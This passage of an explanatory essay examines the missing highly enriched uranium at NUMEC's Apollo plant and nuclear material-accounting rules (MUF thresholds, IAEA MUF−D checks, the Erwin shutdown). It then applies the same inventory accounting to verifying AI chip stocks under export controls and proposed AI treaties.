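| If all 126 kg got stuck after 1968 | 269 | 68 | 337 |
| If all 126 kg got stuck by 1968 | 143 | 194 | 337 |

Between 42% and 80% of the 337 kg therefore dates from the years through 1968. Mattson and Gilinsky both attribute most of the loss to the period when NUMEC's original managers ran the plant. That is likely but not certain. *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?* (Gilinsky and Mattson, 2014) gives a loss of more than 330 kg by 1968, which conflicts with the department's 269 kg and looks like the figure for the plant's whole life.

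Gilinsky's earlier rate of 2% is also well above the 1.2% that the General Accounting Office reported for losses through 1966. Both rates can be right, because the auditors counted uranium-235 at every enrichment and Gilinsky counted only HEU. NUMEC had received about 21,750 kg of uranium-235 by the end of 1966. If HEU made up less than about 60% of that but accounted for nearly all the losses, the HEU loss rate would exceed 2%. This is possible because NUMEC made a lot of low-enriched fuel, but some of the losses were low-enriched uranium too. The auditors' 1.2% is the safer number because anyone can check it against the plant's receipts.

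Another difficulty is that the department's 269 kg may include known waste. It is very close to the 260 kg that the auditors reported through 1966, which was the total loss before deducting known waste. If the department's figure does include that waste, part of the 337 kg had a known destination, even if the estimates were rough. Gilinsky himself puts the unexplained loss by 1968 at about 200 kg. On that basis, about 270 kg is unexplained over the life of the plant.

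Even if the loss rate really fell, theft would not be the only possible explanation, because the dusty Westinghouse job had ended and the AEC had tightened its accounting rules. The later losses also count against the claim that ordinary operation can't explain the earlier ones. The plant lost roughly 194 kg in its last ten years, mostly under Babcock & Wilcox, which Gilinsky does not accuse of anything.

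### Traces of uranium near Dimona

In about 1968 the CIA reportedly took environmental samples in Israel that contained HEU from the American enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. If that is true, it is the most important evidence in the case. But everything publicly known about the samples comes from people recounting conversations.

In a June 1978 memo, Seaborg, the former AEC chairman, wrote that two Department of Energy inspectors had visited him and told him that uranium identifiable as Portsmouth's had been picked up in Israel. In January 1979 the Washington Star, citing government sources, reported that Alfred Starbird, a retired general, had told investigators he heard much the same from a CIA official. Gilinsky attended a February 1976 briefing at the NRC where Carl Duckett, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, said that the missing uranium had ended up in Israel.

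Mattson's argument starts from a sample of uranium enriched to 97.7%. He writes that only the Portsmouth plant produced uranium at that level, and that all of it went into naval reactor fuel, which NUMEC helped to make. The United States also exported HEU to Israel legally. The Department of Energy lists exports of 19 kg of uranium, about half of it enriched above 90%. Mattson says the exported HEU was 93% enriched and was for a research reactor at Nahal Soreq, 100 km from Dimona. Legal exports therefore could not explain the sample.

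The weak point is the 97.7% figure, which Mattson introduces with an "if". The CIA has released neither the measurement nor the name of the laboratory that made it. Some officials who heard about the samples found them less convincing than Mattson did. Edward Giller, another general whom the CIA briefed in 1977, warned that human sources might have supplied poor information. Giller also raised the legal exports as a possible explanation, as did Seaborg in his memo.

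Even if the 97.7% enrichment were confirmed, it would point to the naval fuel industry, not specifically to Apollo. Shapiro told Congress that NUMEC had competed with quite a few other firms for naval work. The figure also does not match the best-documented shortage. The uranium missing from the Westinghouse rocket contract was 93% enriched, so a thief would have had to take naval uranium from another job. NUMEC could then have covered that loss with Westinghouse's uranium, the way the AEC thought it had covered ordinary losses.

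Investigators had already followed one false lead based on uranium's composition. According to the Washington Post's *Lost Uranium Mystery* (1977), the AEC and the CIA at first suspected China because debris from its first nuclear test, in 1964, resembled the missing uranium. They dropped the suspicion when the AEC concluded that China had its own source.

CIA officials expressed more confidence to some audiences than to others. Theodore Shackley, who briefed officials and members of Congress in 1977, told Representative Morris Udall that the agency had no hard intelligence clearly linking NUMEC to Israeli uranium bombs. In February 1978 the CIA told the NRC that a diversion was "a likely possibility". An outline of that briefing mentions deductive reasoning about how Israel had obtained uranium, which suggests that analysts started from the fact that Israel had uranium and inferred that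 it came from NUMEC. John Marcum of the National Security Council staff, who heard the evidence from Shackley, called the case "persuasive, though not conclusive".

In 2014 a federal declassification panel released the April 1968 letter in which Richard Helms, the CIA director, asked the attorney general to investigate Shapiro. Twelve lines just before the request are still blacked out. The CIA has also withheld the four-page paper it showed the NRC in 1978 and the operational files behind its summaries. It says releasing them would expose its sources and methods.

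### The visitors of September 1968

On September 10, 1968, four Israelis visited NUMEC at Apollo. The visit is the best-documented episode in the case because officials at the AEC, NUMEC and the FBI all wrote about it that month. Avraham Hermoni was the scientific counselor at the Israeli embassy and had been technical director of Israel's weapons development authority. NUMEC described Rafael Eitan to the AEC as a chemist in the defense ministry, but he was a senior intelligence officer who had led the capture of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in 1960. The other two, Avraham Bendor and Ephraim Biegun, said they worked for a "Department of Electronics" but actually worked in intelligence.

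NUMEC's security manager told the AEC that the men had met Shapiro and four of his staff to discuss small electric generators powered by plutonium-238. Gilinsky finds this hard to believe. He thinks Shapiro must have known who Eitan was, and that Bendor, who had arranged the logistics of the Eichmann operation, was the right man to work out how to move uranium off the site. Gilinsky is inferring this, since he cites no record of a discussion about moving uranium.

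The generators were more than a cover story. FBI reports show that Shapiro discussed the project with Hermoni and Biegun again on September 30 and wrote to Seaborg about the licensing rules. Seaborg replied on November 20 with the conditions for exporting the generators.

The visit also came more than three years after the AEC found the shortage, so the men can't have come to arrange the theft of uranium that was already missing. They might have been planning another theft, but the accounts make a large one at that time unlikely. If the auditors' figure of 260 kg missing through 1966 and the Energy Department's figure of 269 kg through 1968 are comparable, the plant lost only about 9 kg between those dates. The visit does show that intelligence officers had easy access to NUMEC and that the AEC approved their entry without knowing who they were.

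### The loading dock and the shipments to Israel

Only one person is known to have described what might have been a theft in progress. On March 21, 1980, a former Apollo employee, whose name the FBI has withheld, told agents that he had gone out to the loading dock for some air one night in late March or early April 1965. He said he saw two men loading long tubes into steel cabinets on a flatbed truck while Shapiro paced nearby. The tubes held canisters of the kind the plant normally used for highly enriched uranium. He read on the shipping order that the equipment was going to Israel by ship. Someone then snatched the clipboard away, and an armed guard ordered him off the dock. The next day, he said, the personnel manager threatened to fire him if he talked.

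The date fits, because Oak Ridge staff found the shortage at the end of April. But newspapers had been writing about the case for years by the time he spoke to the FBI. He said he had waited 15 years because he had a large family to support. He also had a grievance against the plant's owner, Babcock & Wilcox, which had fired him in 1978 for job abandonment after an illness he blamed on his work. He recognized the canisters but did not see what was in them, and NUMEC had legitimate business with Israel. Mattson does not know why the FBI dropped the matter. Gilinsky, who cites similar stories from other former employees, concedes that they are now difficult to assess.

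Investigators could have tested parts of the story. The FBI report identifies two of the men on the dock as the shipping foreman and a truck driver. A shipping line would have had its own record of the cargo, which might have shown whether NUMEC sent equipment to Israel that week, though not whether uranium was inside.

NUMEC certainly shipped equipment to Israel. It co-owned a company called Isorad with the Israeli government to develop machines that preserve food with radiation. In November 1968 an informant gave the FBI a four-page description of how NUMEC packed the machines. He said it would have been simple to hide large quantities of HEU inside, but did not claim to have seen anyone do this.

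Gilinsky adds that in December 1963 NUMEC delivered a 600-pound package, labeled as neutron sources, to the Israeli airline El Al. He connects this with the AEC's 1965 inventory, which he says showed that more HEU went missing in 1963 than in any other year. NUMEC's records are too poor to date the losses to a particular year. A package of neutron sources would also be expected to be heavy, because they need thick shielding.

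The AEC looked for evidence of smuggling. The Washington Post reported that AEC staff checked the documents and weights for all 59 of NUMEC's overseas orders and found one discrepancy, a shipment to West Germany that was 26 pounds short. Smuggling would instead have made a shipment contain more uranium than its papers showed. The staff also seized two shipments bound for France and found that the contents closely matched the papers. But NUMEC sent both after the shortage was known, and a thief would have been unlikely to ship stolen uranium as a declared uranium order. Opening irradiators and neutron sources bound for Israel before they left would have been a better test, but the AEC did not do this at the time.

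### Shapiro's denials

Two FBI agents questioned Shapiro on June 27, 1977. He said nothing had ever been diverted from NUMEC, the chance of anyone managing a diversion was tiny, and he had no part in any. He also said he had never knowingly had contact with foreign intelligence officers. The agents did not challenge this, although he had met Eitan and his companions at Apollo and had talked repeatedly with Hermoni. Gilinsky and Mattson report that he later acknowledged knowing Binyamin Blumberg, who headed the Israeli agency that collected scientific intelligence.

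In December 1978 Shapiro answered Udall's questions at an informal meeting, accompanied by three lawyers but not under oath. In the House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs' transcript, *Informal Meeting* (1978), he says that about 25 private investors put up roughly $250,000 to start NUMEC, and that the largest, a local steel company, held about 30% of the stock. He flatly denied that Israel had invested in the company or helped arrange its loans. A 1972 CIA memo had raised the possibility that NUMEC's founders intended the company from the start as a source of uranium for an Israeli bomb, but Shapiro said that he had wanted to own a business.

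His sympathy for Israel is not in dispute. In November 1968, FBI wiretaps recorded him saying that he was more valuable to Israel if he stayed in the United States. That month he hosted Hermoni and a group of American scientists and engineers at his home, and he later told the AEC that they had discussed how to help Israel with technical problems. This might show that he was willing to pass on knowledge, and the FBI considered him a security risk. But these facts are weak evidence of uranium theft, because many people with the same loyalties would never have considered stealing bomb material.

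### Inquiries without an answer

The investigations began late and were often narrow. In February 1966 Seaborg told Congress that an FBI inquiry was not warranted, because the AEC had no evidence or suspicion that anyone had broken the law. When FBI agents interviewed Shapiro that June, they asked whether he should have registered as an agent of a foreign government but did not ask about the missing uranium. The AEC interviewed 37 people, most of them current or former NUMEC employees, and reported that none had provided evidence of a diversion. Gilinsky says that the AEC lawyer in charge made sure the team took no written statements.

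Helms's letter led to a second FBI investigation, which relied heavily on wiretaps. In January 1969 the bureau's Pittsburgh office reported that the question of diversion "has not been resolved" and that agents had interviewed relatively few people. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI director, wanted the AEC to revoke Shapiro's security clearance. The AEC interviewed Shapiro and declined to act, and Hoover closed the investigation that September. In 1971 the AEC commissioners settled the dispute by finding Shapiro a job at Westinghouse that did not require a clearance.

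Duckett's 1976 briefing reopened the case. Attorney General Edward Levi told President Ford that the FBI had never properly investigated the missing uranium, and he listed ten possible violations of criminal law. Some, such as concealing a felony, seemed to concern federal officials rather than NUMEC. The new FBI investigation continued until about 1980, although by November 1977 the Washington Post had reported that the bureau had found "no evidence of any crime".

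By then the process-loss explanation was politically useful. In August 1977 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, told Carter that there was evidence on both sides and that one had to judge by instinct. He added that the administration would have trouble keeping attention on the technical arguments of the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), the successor to the AEC, and away from the CIA's information. His memo is a reason to give little weight to public statements from those years that there was no evidence of diversion, though it doesn't show that the technical arguments were wrong.

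The General Accounting Office reviewed the case again in 1978 and could not say whether uranium had been diverted. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* quotes the auditors' complaint that the CIA and the FBI had repeatedly denied them documents. Joseph Hendrie, the NRC chairman, told Congress the same year that the agency had seen no hard proof either way. He had said earlier that the NRC had to assume, for regulatory purposes, that a diversion could have happened.

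NRC staff then studied how hard a theft would have been. Mattson reports that Altman and colleagues concluded in 1980 that removing the uranium would have been relatively easy. Their description of the AEC's security standards supports this. The strictest rules for material in use were meant to stop unauthorized people from removing it undetected, so they would not have stopped a manager. For less than 15 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched oxide, the standards required little more than a locked store and a responsible custodian. Someone could therefore have taken a significant quantity in two batches, each small enough to fall under the weakest rules.

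By contrast, Charles Keller, who had led Oak Ridge's oversight of the plant's accounts, told the FBI in 1979 that he thought sloppy operation had probably caused most of the loss, and that removing 50 kg would have required many people to conspire. But he also said that if he were planning to steal uranium, he would choose exactly this kind of plant.

Shapiro died in 2016 at 96, and nobody was ever charged. Mattson suggests this was because prosecutors could not have used the warrantless wiretaps, because the CIA did not want to reveal its sources, or because of foreign policy concerns. A simpler possibility is that the evidence would not have convinced a jury. Gilinsky considers theft proven beyond a reasonable doubt, while Mattson, who has written about the case with him, calls the evidence "strong but not incontrovertible".

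Mattson's wording is closer to the public evidence, though "strong" depends heavily on an unpublished measurement. Ordinary losses probably account for most of the missing uranium, given how much was stuck in the building and how much went missing under later owners. But some could also have been stolen, because the plant's accounts would look much the same if a thief had taken 25 or 50 kg of it.

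### Digging up the Parks Township dump

Some of the missing uranium may be in NUMEC's old waste dump in Parks Township, a few miles from Apollo. The company and its successor buried radioactive waste there from 1960 to 1970. The US Army Corps of Engineers began excavating the 44-acre site on April 7, 2026 (Byrne 2026, *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Begins Excavation at Shallow Land Disposal Area*). Crews are starting with the topsoil over Trench 8, one of ten trenches.

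An earlier attempt to remove the waste ended in 2011, when the Corps found severe safety violations by its contractor, as TribLive reported. This time the contractors have built a laboratory and a water treatment plant on the site. They plan to X-ray everything they dig up, test it for radiation, and ship it away by truck and rail. Hoodline's *Crews Finally Tear Into Apollo's Long Hidden Nuclear Dump* (2026), relaying a CBS Pittsburgh report, says workers will remove the waste in layers about six inches deep and that preparing the site has already cost more than $400 million.

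Robert Alvarez, a former Department of Energy adviser who doubts the diversion theory, thinks the excavation is the only way to find out what happened. In *Nuclear material doled out 'like it was candy' 50 years ago* (Thomas, 2017), he says nobody can calculate what went into the plant and what came out until the dump is empty.

The calculation would be difficult even then. The Valley News Dispatch gives an estimate of 36,000 tons of waste. If all 337 kg of the missing uranium-235 were in it, the average concentration would be only about 10 parts per million. An error of one part per million in that average would shift the total by 33 kg, more than a significant quantity. Instruments accurate enough to sort waste for safe disposal may not be accurate enough to determine how much of the missing uranium it contains.

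The trenches also contain low-enriched uranium and waste from after 1965, which the crews would have to distinguish from the HEU missing in 1965. The AEC had already deducted some buried waste as a known loss, so only uranium beyond that amount would reduce the gap. NUMEC's 1962 and 1963 pits had yielded just 7.4 kg. The soil beneath the 1963 pit held about 2 parts per million of uranium-235, and at that concentration the whole dump would hold about 65 kg.

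Finding 200 kg of unrecorded HEU in the trenches would make a large theft much less likely. Finding 20 kg would strengthen the case for theft only slightly, because the plant also lost uranium to the river and the air, where nobody can recover it. Officials expect the removal to take six to eight years, so the trenches should be empty between 2032 and 2034.

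## How an unexplained gap is investigated under present rules

A US plant that handles bomb-usable uranium or plutonium must now take inventory at least every six months. Its staff have 45 days from the start of the inventory to calculate the MUF and decide whether it is too large. The AEC had no such limit when it surveyed Apollo in 1965. International inspectors have a harder job because the government that controls the plant may be the thief, and the plant's staff may have falsified the records.

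### The US limits for bomb-usable material

The strictest rules cover plants licensed for a "formula quantity", which for HEU is 5 kg of uranium-235 or more. After each stocktaking, staff calculate the MUF and its standard error, the American name for sigma MUF. eCFR's *§ 74.59 Quality assurance and accounting requirements* requires them to investigate and report a standard error of 0.1% or more of the active inventory. They must do the same for a MUF that exceeds both three standard errors and a fixed minimum of 300 grams of uranium-235 in HEU or 200 grams of plutonium.

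Coleman defines active inventory as all the material that could have contributed to the MUF because someone measured it during the period. A kilogram measured on arrival and again on departure counts twice, so the active inventory of a busy plant is roughly double the amount that passes through.

The hypothetical plant with 5 kg of waste shows how the two tests work together. Its receipts, removals and closing stock add up to an active inventory of about 1,993 kg, so its standard error has to stay below 2.0 kg. The actual standard error is 2.6 kg, so the plant fails the first test. It passes the second only because its measurements are so imprecise that three standard errors, or 7.8 kg, exceed its MUF of 7 kg.

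Most of that error comes from 20 kg of dirty scrap. The rule requires a plant to recover scrap it cannot measure to within 5%, normally within six months of the end of the period. The plant is exempt if it can show that the scrap will not push the standard error over the limit. If the staff dissolve this scrap and measure it properly, the standard error falls to 1.7 kg and the threshold to 5.0 kg. A 7 kg gap then requires an investigation, although no uranium has moved.

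The limits are looser for less dangerous material. FindLaw reproduces the rule for the middle category, which for HEU covers plants with more than 1 kg but less than 5 kg of uranium-235.

| Plant | Longest interval between counts | Limit on standard error | Results due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula quantity of bomb-usable material | 6 months | 0.1% | 45 days |
| Middle category | 9 months | 0.125% | 60 days |
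| Ordinary reactor fuel | about 12 months | 0.125% | 60 days |

Six months is a long time to wait to discover a theft of uranium, so plants in the top category also test each stage of the process separately. *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material* requires the test to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the sudden loss of 5 kg of uranium-235 within three working days, or within seven calendar days for material that is less directly usable in a bomb or harder to carry off.

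A plant must report a known theft much sooner than a gap in its accounts. According to eCFR's *General Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*, it must tell the NRC within one hour of discovering a loss, a theft or an attempted theft, but this rule does not cover inventory differences or measured discards. The exemption is sensible because almost every stocktaking produces a difference, but it means the staff's classification of a shortage affects how quickly the government hears about it.

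### The rules in late 2026

The NRC adopted § 74.59 in 1987 and last amended it in 2003, and the text was still in place in mid-July 2026. The agency has been rewriting many of its other rules under a May 2025 executive order to reduce burdens on the industry. Its proposal for fuel plants, *Modernizing Materials Licensing*, does not list Part 74, which contains the accounting rules. The NRC's *Modernizing security requirements* (2026) names four other parts as the main ones it would change, including the one on guards and physical protection.

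A third proposal, for very small reactors, does list Part 74, according to HPS (2026), the professional society for radiation safety specialists. Because it is a licensing rule for reactors, it is unlikely to relax the limits for plants that process loose HEU. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) scheduled the final versions of the three rules for September, October and November 2026. Neither of the two proposals that matter most to fuel plants was aimed at the six-month count or the 0.1% limit.

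### What the staff do next

Each plant writes its procedures for resolving an alarm into a plan that the NRC reviews. The NRC's *Acceptable Standard Format and Content for the Material Control and Accounting Plan*, a draft guide from 2013, covers response times, missing items and how to handle an allegation of theft. An investigation usually starts with the quickest and easiest checks.

If a drum moved between two areas during the count, both areas may have counted it, or neither. The rule requires cutoff procedures to prevent this and a signed form for every transfer between custodians. At Apollo, these forms piled up or disappeared.

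The staff then check the measurements. They can rely on the earlier value for a container with an intact seal, but the rule requires them to remeasure material without that protection. They also check how the instruments performed on standards of known content. They investigate any result that would occur by chance less than once in 20 times. If a result would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times, they stop using the instrument for accounting until it is back under control. If they find a bias, they correct the individual items or the MUF itself.

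If the gap remains, crews scan the equipment for holdup and may clean it out. They also search waste drums, neighboring areas and anywhere else the material could have gone by mistake. The accountants compare the gap with the plant's past MUFs, and a gap more than three standard deviations outside that record requires a further report to a senior NRC official. A drawback of this comparison is that a plant whose accounts have always been erratic gets a wider limit. If past MUFs varied with a standard deviation of 4 kg, a new gap has to exceed about 12 kg to trigger the report, even if measurement error should produce only half that variation.

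The NRC can order a second stocktaking. That normally means stopping production, which also keeps more material from moving during the search. Section 74.59 does not set a MUF that automatically requires a plant to shut down, so the decision depends on the plant's license and the NRC.

Investigators can easily make the mistake of looking only for errors that shrink the gap. Suppose the true shortage is 7 kg, and the staff have also overlooked 4 kg in a cabinet and counted another 4 kg twice. The two mistakes cancel out, so the MUF is 7 kg. If investigators look only for missing uranium, they find the cabinet, reduce the gap to 3 kg and stop because the figure is now below the threshold. If they also look for double counting, they get back to 7 kg. The rule helps by requiring accounting staff to be independent of production, because production managers have the most to gain from ending the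 search early.

### Explanations that can turn out wrong

"Normal process losses" can explain a gap of 2 kg or 50 kg, in any year and at any plant. Nothing the investigators find could contradict this explanation, so its fit with the gap is hardly evidence that it is true. An explanation becomes useful when it implies something that investigators can look for and would probably not find if the explanation were false.

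| Explanation | What should be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A scale reads high | A certified weight also reads high, and the gap grows with the amount weighed | The weight reads correctly |
| Holdup in a new line | Detectors find deposits there, and cleaning produces an apparent gain | The crew recovers too little |
| Understated waste | Stored drums contain more than their labels state | Remeasured drums match their labels |
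| A leak | There is liquid in the sump, and the losses began on a particular date | The sump is dry |
| A recording error | One identifiable entry is wrong | The entry matches the signed form |

Workers could test Shapiro's explanation for the missing Westinghouse uranium by digging up the burial pits. It turned out to be mostly wrong, but it gave investigators a place to look. NUMEC's proposal to value its used filters at whatever amount was missing could not be tested, because that value would match the gap by definition.

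Comparing losses with throughput can help separate the causes. Suppose a plant receives 500 kg in one half-year, 1,000 kg in the next and 1,500 kg in the third. If the receiving scale reads 0.4% high, the apparent losses should be about 2, 4 and 6 kg. Holdup in new equipment would more likely produce a large loss at first and little afterward. If the plant receives nothing for six months but the losses continue, the scale cannot be the cause. A thief might also take more when the plant is busy, so losses that rise with throughput are a reason to test the scale, not proof that it is wrong.

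The isotopic mix can rule out an explanation even when the quantity fits. If the missing uranium was 93% enriched, 10 kg of uranium-235 in a deposit enriched to 4% does not account for it. Dates can also rule out an explanation. A pipe that broke in January cannot explain a loss the previous summer, although an earlier, smaller leak from the same pipe might.

When a crew recovers only part of the missing material from a duct, the rest may be in other ducts, but that is a new claim, and someone has to scan those ducts to check it.

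### When the plant's own figures are false

All this assumes that any errors in the records are accidental. A dishonest operator can take 25 kg of uranium from a store, leave the old weights on the labels and report a MUF of zero. The accounts balance because the operator reports both the book inventory and the physical inventory. US plants have to guard against employees who do this. The NRC's *Acceptable Standard Format and Content for the Fundamental Nuclear Material Control Plan*, its 2022 guide for the middle category, calls for checks and balances that can detect falsified data. The IAEA has to allow for the whole plant being involved.

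Its inspectors therefore make their own measurements. The operator first gives them a list of every container and its contents. The inspectors then choose containers at random and weigh them, measure their radiation or send samples to the agency's laboratory. The operator commits to its figures before knowing which containers the inspectors will choose, so it cannot easily falsify only the figures that will go unchecked.

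For each group of similar containers, the inspectors calculate

group difference = N × average of (operator's value − inspector's value)

where N is the number of containers in the group and the average covers only those in the sample. They add up the groups with the same signs as in the MUF, plus for opening inventory and receipts and minus for removals and closing inventory. The total is called D. If the inspectors measured everything, subtracting D from the operator's MUF would replace every one of the operator's figures with the inspectors' own. With a sample, MUF − D is an estimate of that independent MUF.

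Suppose the closing inventory has 100 cans, each labeled as containing 5 kg of uranium-235, and someone has removed a quarter of a kilogram from each. The operator's MUF is zero. The inspectors measure ten cans and find an average of 4.75 kg, so the group difference is 100 × 0.25, or 25 kg. Because the cans are in the closing inventory, D is minus 25 kg, and MUF − D is 0 − (−25), or 25 kg. If the operator had taken the same 25 kg without changing any records, the MUF would be 25 kg and D would be zero, so MUF − D would still be 25 kg. The statistic is useful because it should give the same answer whether or not the operator hides the theft.

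The IAEA's random sampling of liquid waste at the Tokai reprocessing plant was a comparison of this kind, and the samples were worth taking even if nobody suspected falsification.

### Where MUF − D is weak

The inspectors' own measurement errors limit what they can detect. Suppose their instrument has a random error of 1% on each can and a systematic error of 1%. If they sample ten cans, the uncertainty for the 500 kg store is about 5 kg, so a shortage of 25 kg is obvious. For a store of 1,000 such cans, holding 5,000 kg, the uncertainty is about 52 kg. If a thief took 25 grams from each of those cans, 25 kg in total, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have only a 12% chance of detecting it. More samples would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty is systematic.

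A thief can also empty a few cans instead of skimming all of them. If five of the 100 cans are empty, a random sample of ten has a 58% chance of missing all five. The inspectors need to check 45 cans to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. They therefore combine quick checks on many containers to find empty ones with accurate measurements on a few to find small shortfalls.

Some material is hard for inspectors to measure independently. An operator who steals 5 kg and records it as waste already in a burial ground may leave them nothing to sample, so neither the MUF nor D reveals the theft. Holdup inside sealed equipment presents a similar problem. If the operator has tampered with the scale that inspectors use, or with the standard they use to calibrate their own instruments, the two sets of measurements will agree even though both are wrong.

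A large MUF − D can come from an honest operator's biased scale, so it does not prove that anyone lied. The inspectors have to ask for records, take more samples and test the operator's explanation as they would any other. Under the IAEA's standard agreement with governments, the technical result for each accounting area is a statement of its MUF and the limits of accuracy. If the agency cannot verify that a country has not diverted material, its board can report this to the United Nations, by which point the question is largely political.

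### The shutdown at Erwin

Nuclear Fuel Services, in Erwin, Tennessee, makes fuel for the US Navy's reactors. In 1979 it stopped production after an inventory in which it could not account for some HEU, reportedly at least 9 kg, or about a third of a significant quantity. As far as is publicly known, the recount and search that followed did not fully explain the shortage or turn up proof of theft. The NRC let the plant resume work in early 1980.

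A shortage of 9 kg was large even for a plant with a poor record. The company's losses after 1968 averaged about 6 kg a year by the Department of Energy's figures, so this one count showed an apparent loss equal to about 18 months at that rate. The present rule would require an investigation of a 9 kg gap at any plant that met the 0.1% limit and had an active inventory below 3,000 kg.

The usual explanations for such a gap could all have been checked at Erwin, at least in principle. Holdup should have been in the ducts and process lines, where crews have the best chance of finding it when the plant is stopped. Understated waste should have shown up in the drums and tanks still on site. A measurement bias should have appeared when staff retested their instruments, and it should have affected earlier balances too. Enrichment offered another check, because naval fuel uranium was more highly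 enriched than most other HEU, and a deposit from different work would not have matched. Material that had already gone up the stack or into the river could not be recovered, so any explanation that relied on those losses had to rest on an estimate.

The decision to reopen was a judgment about whether the plant could operate securely, and it did not establish where the uranium had gone. The Navy also needed the fuel, which was a reason to avoid a long closure whatever the accounting showed. Neither the shutdown nor the restart is therefore evidence of whether the uranium was stolen or lost innocently.

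At the time of the shutdown, plants with HEU had to take inventory every two months. The NRC's 1987 rule lengthened the interval to six months but added frequent tests of each process stage. Under this system, a sudden loss of 9 kg from one stage should trigger an alarm within days. A slow loss spread over many stages might still go undetected until the next inventory, or even after it.

### Do the thresholds make large losses routine?

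Cochran and Lyman objected that international safeguards allow larger unexplained losses at larger plants, and the same objection applies to the US limits. The next table gives quantities in kilograms of uranium-235 for plants whose standard error is at the 0.1% limit and whose active inventory is twice their throughput.

| Throughput in six months | Standard error | Threshold | Chance that a loss of 25 kg exceeds it |
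|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 3 | over 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 12 | 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 30 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 60 | 4% |

The rule is therefore strict for a small plant and weak for a very large one. Even a small plant can lose a lot over time without exceeding the threshold. Apollo's unexplained loss of 93.8 kg averaged 5.9 kg per half-year. The present threshold for a plant that size would be at least 5.4 kg, so a steady loss at Apollo's average rate might have exceeded it only occasionally.

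The NRC holds that an investigation becomes compulsory at the threshold, but that plants are not entitled to lose smaller amounts. The threshold is deliberately high, at three standard errors. Measurement error alone would produce an apparent loss that large about once in 740 balances. The agency also relies on other protections, including guards, seals, tests of each process stage and analysis of trends in the test results. Coleman adds that most ordinary fuel plants set internal limits somewhat tighter than the NRC's detection threshold and respond in steps as the gap grows.

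This is a good answer to the charge that the NRC ignores everything below the threshold. It is less convincing on slow theft by someone who knows the limits, because the required comparison with past MUFs begins only after a gap crosses the first threshold. A limit on the cumulative MUF over several years would partly close that loophole, but a constant measurement bias would then also set off alarms.

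The dispute may soon matter for much larger plants. Nuclear News' *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026) reports that the NRC wants to create a simpler way to license commercial reprocessing. The present accounting rule for bomb-usable material exempts reprocessing plants. Alan Kuperman, a critic of IAEA safeguards at such plants, has urged the agency to write accounting rules for them, according to Targeted News Service on December 4, 2026. Extending the present limits to them would be difficult. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year would have an active inventory of about 8,000 kg in six months, so its standard error would have to stay below 8 kg. The standard error would be about 14 kg with the errors that the IAEA expects of modern instruments, before counting waste or material in process. Even if the plant met the limit, its threshold would be 24 kg of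 plutonium, or three significant quantities.

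## AI chips reported as failed, scrapped or lost

Data center staff can count their AI chips exactly, which nobody can do with uranium powder. If the records list 100,000 chips and the staff find 97,000, measurement error can't explain the difference. The owner has to declare the other 3,000 as failed, scrapped, lost or destroyed. Inspectors have to judge whether 3,000 is believable, but published failure rates vary too much to settle the question.

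### Why anyone would count chips

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed to draw images and are now installed by the thousand to train and run AI models. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones to China. It has banned exports there of two widely used Nvidia models, the A100 and the H100, since September 2022, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). The controls have since spread to countries along the smuggling routes. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that on November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licenses unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States.

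An export license covers the sale and shipment of chips but can't keep them in place after they arrive, so someone has to visit the site and count them. Server makers do this to check their customers, and the Commerce Department sends its own inspectors.

A treaty on AI development could require much more counting of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who would count the chips in each declared data center and install cameras to make sure none left. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centers, partly because so few companies make the chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) takes nuclear safeguards as a model, since countries already declare their nuclear material and let international inspectors check the accounts.

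### A balance without measurement error

Chips, like sealed fuel rods, are counted individually, so the MUF formula applies to them in whole numbers. Suppose two owners each start the year with 100,000 chips, buy none, and lose 3,000. The second owner also secretly sells 1,000 chips and reports them as scrap.

| | Honest owner | Dishonest owner |
|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 100,000 | 100,000 |
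| Declared losses | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Book inventory | 97,000 | 96,000 |
| Physical inventory | 97,000 | 96,000 |
| **MUF** | **0** | **0** |
| Secretly sold | 0 | 1,000 |

Both accounts balance exactly, and both counts are correct. The false entry is in the declared losses, as it is at a uranium plant that writes off 8 kg a year as waste but discards only 5 kg.

In some ways chips are easier to safeguard than uranium. Each has a serial number, so inspectors can ask the owner which chips failed, not just how many. Chips also lose value with age, unlike stolen uranium. A smuggler who takes 1,000 chips a year for five years ends up with 5,000, but the oldest are several models out of date and may need repair.

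Nobody has agreed on a significant quantity for chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips in different places could train a large model together. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor fairly small data centers and care about fairly small losses.

### How chips leave service

The word "failed" covers a wide range of faults. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting interrupted training jobs, calls a failure "fatal" if the hardware must be reset, repaired or replaced, and distinguishes this from failures after which the same hardware can be reused immediately. Even a "fatal" failure may need only a reset. At the Chinese company ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, restarting the software resolved 73% of failures.

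A chip that is really broken may go back to the maker. Nvidia's warranty normally lasts three years, and the company usually replaces a defective GPU within that time, according to industry sources quoted by BNN Bloomberg. The replacement keeps the owner's total the same. Inspectors can therefore ask an owner who scraps large numbers of chips less than three years old why it apparently turned down free replacements.

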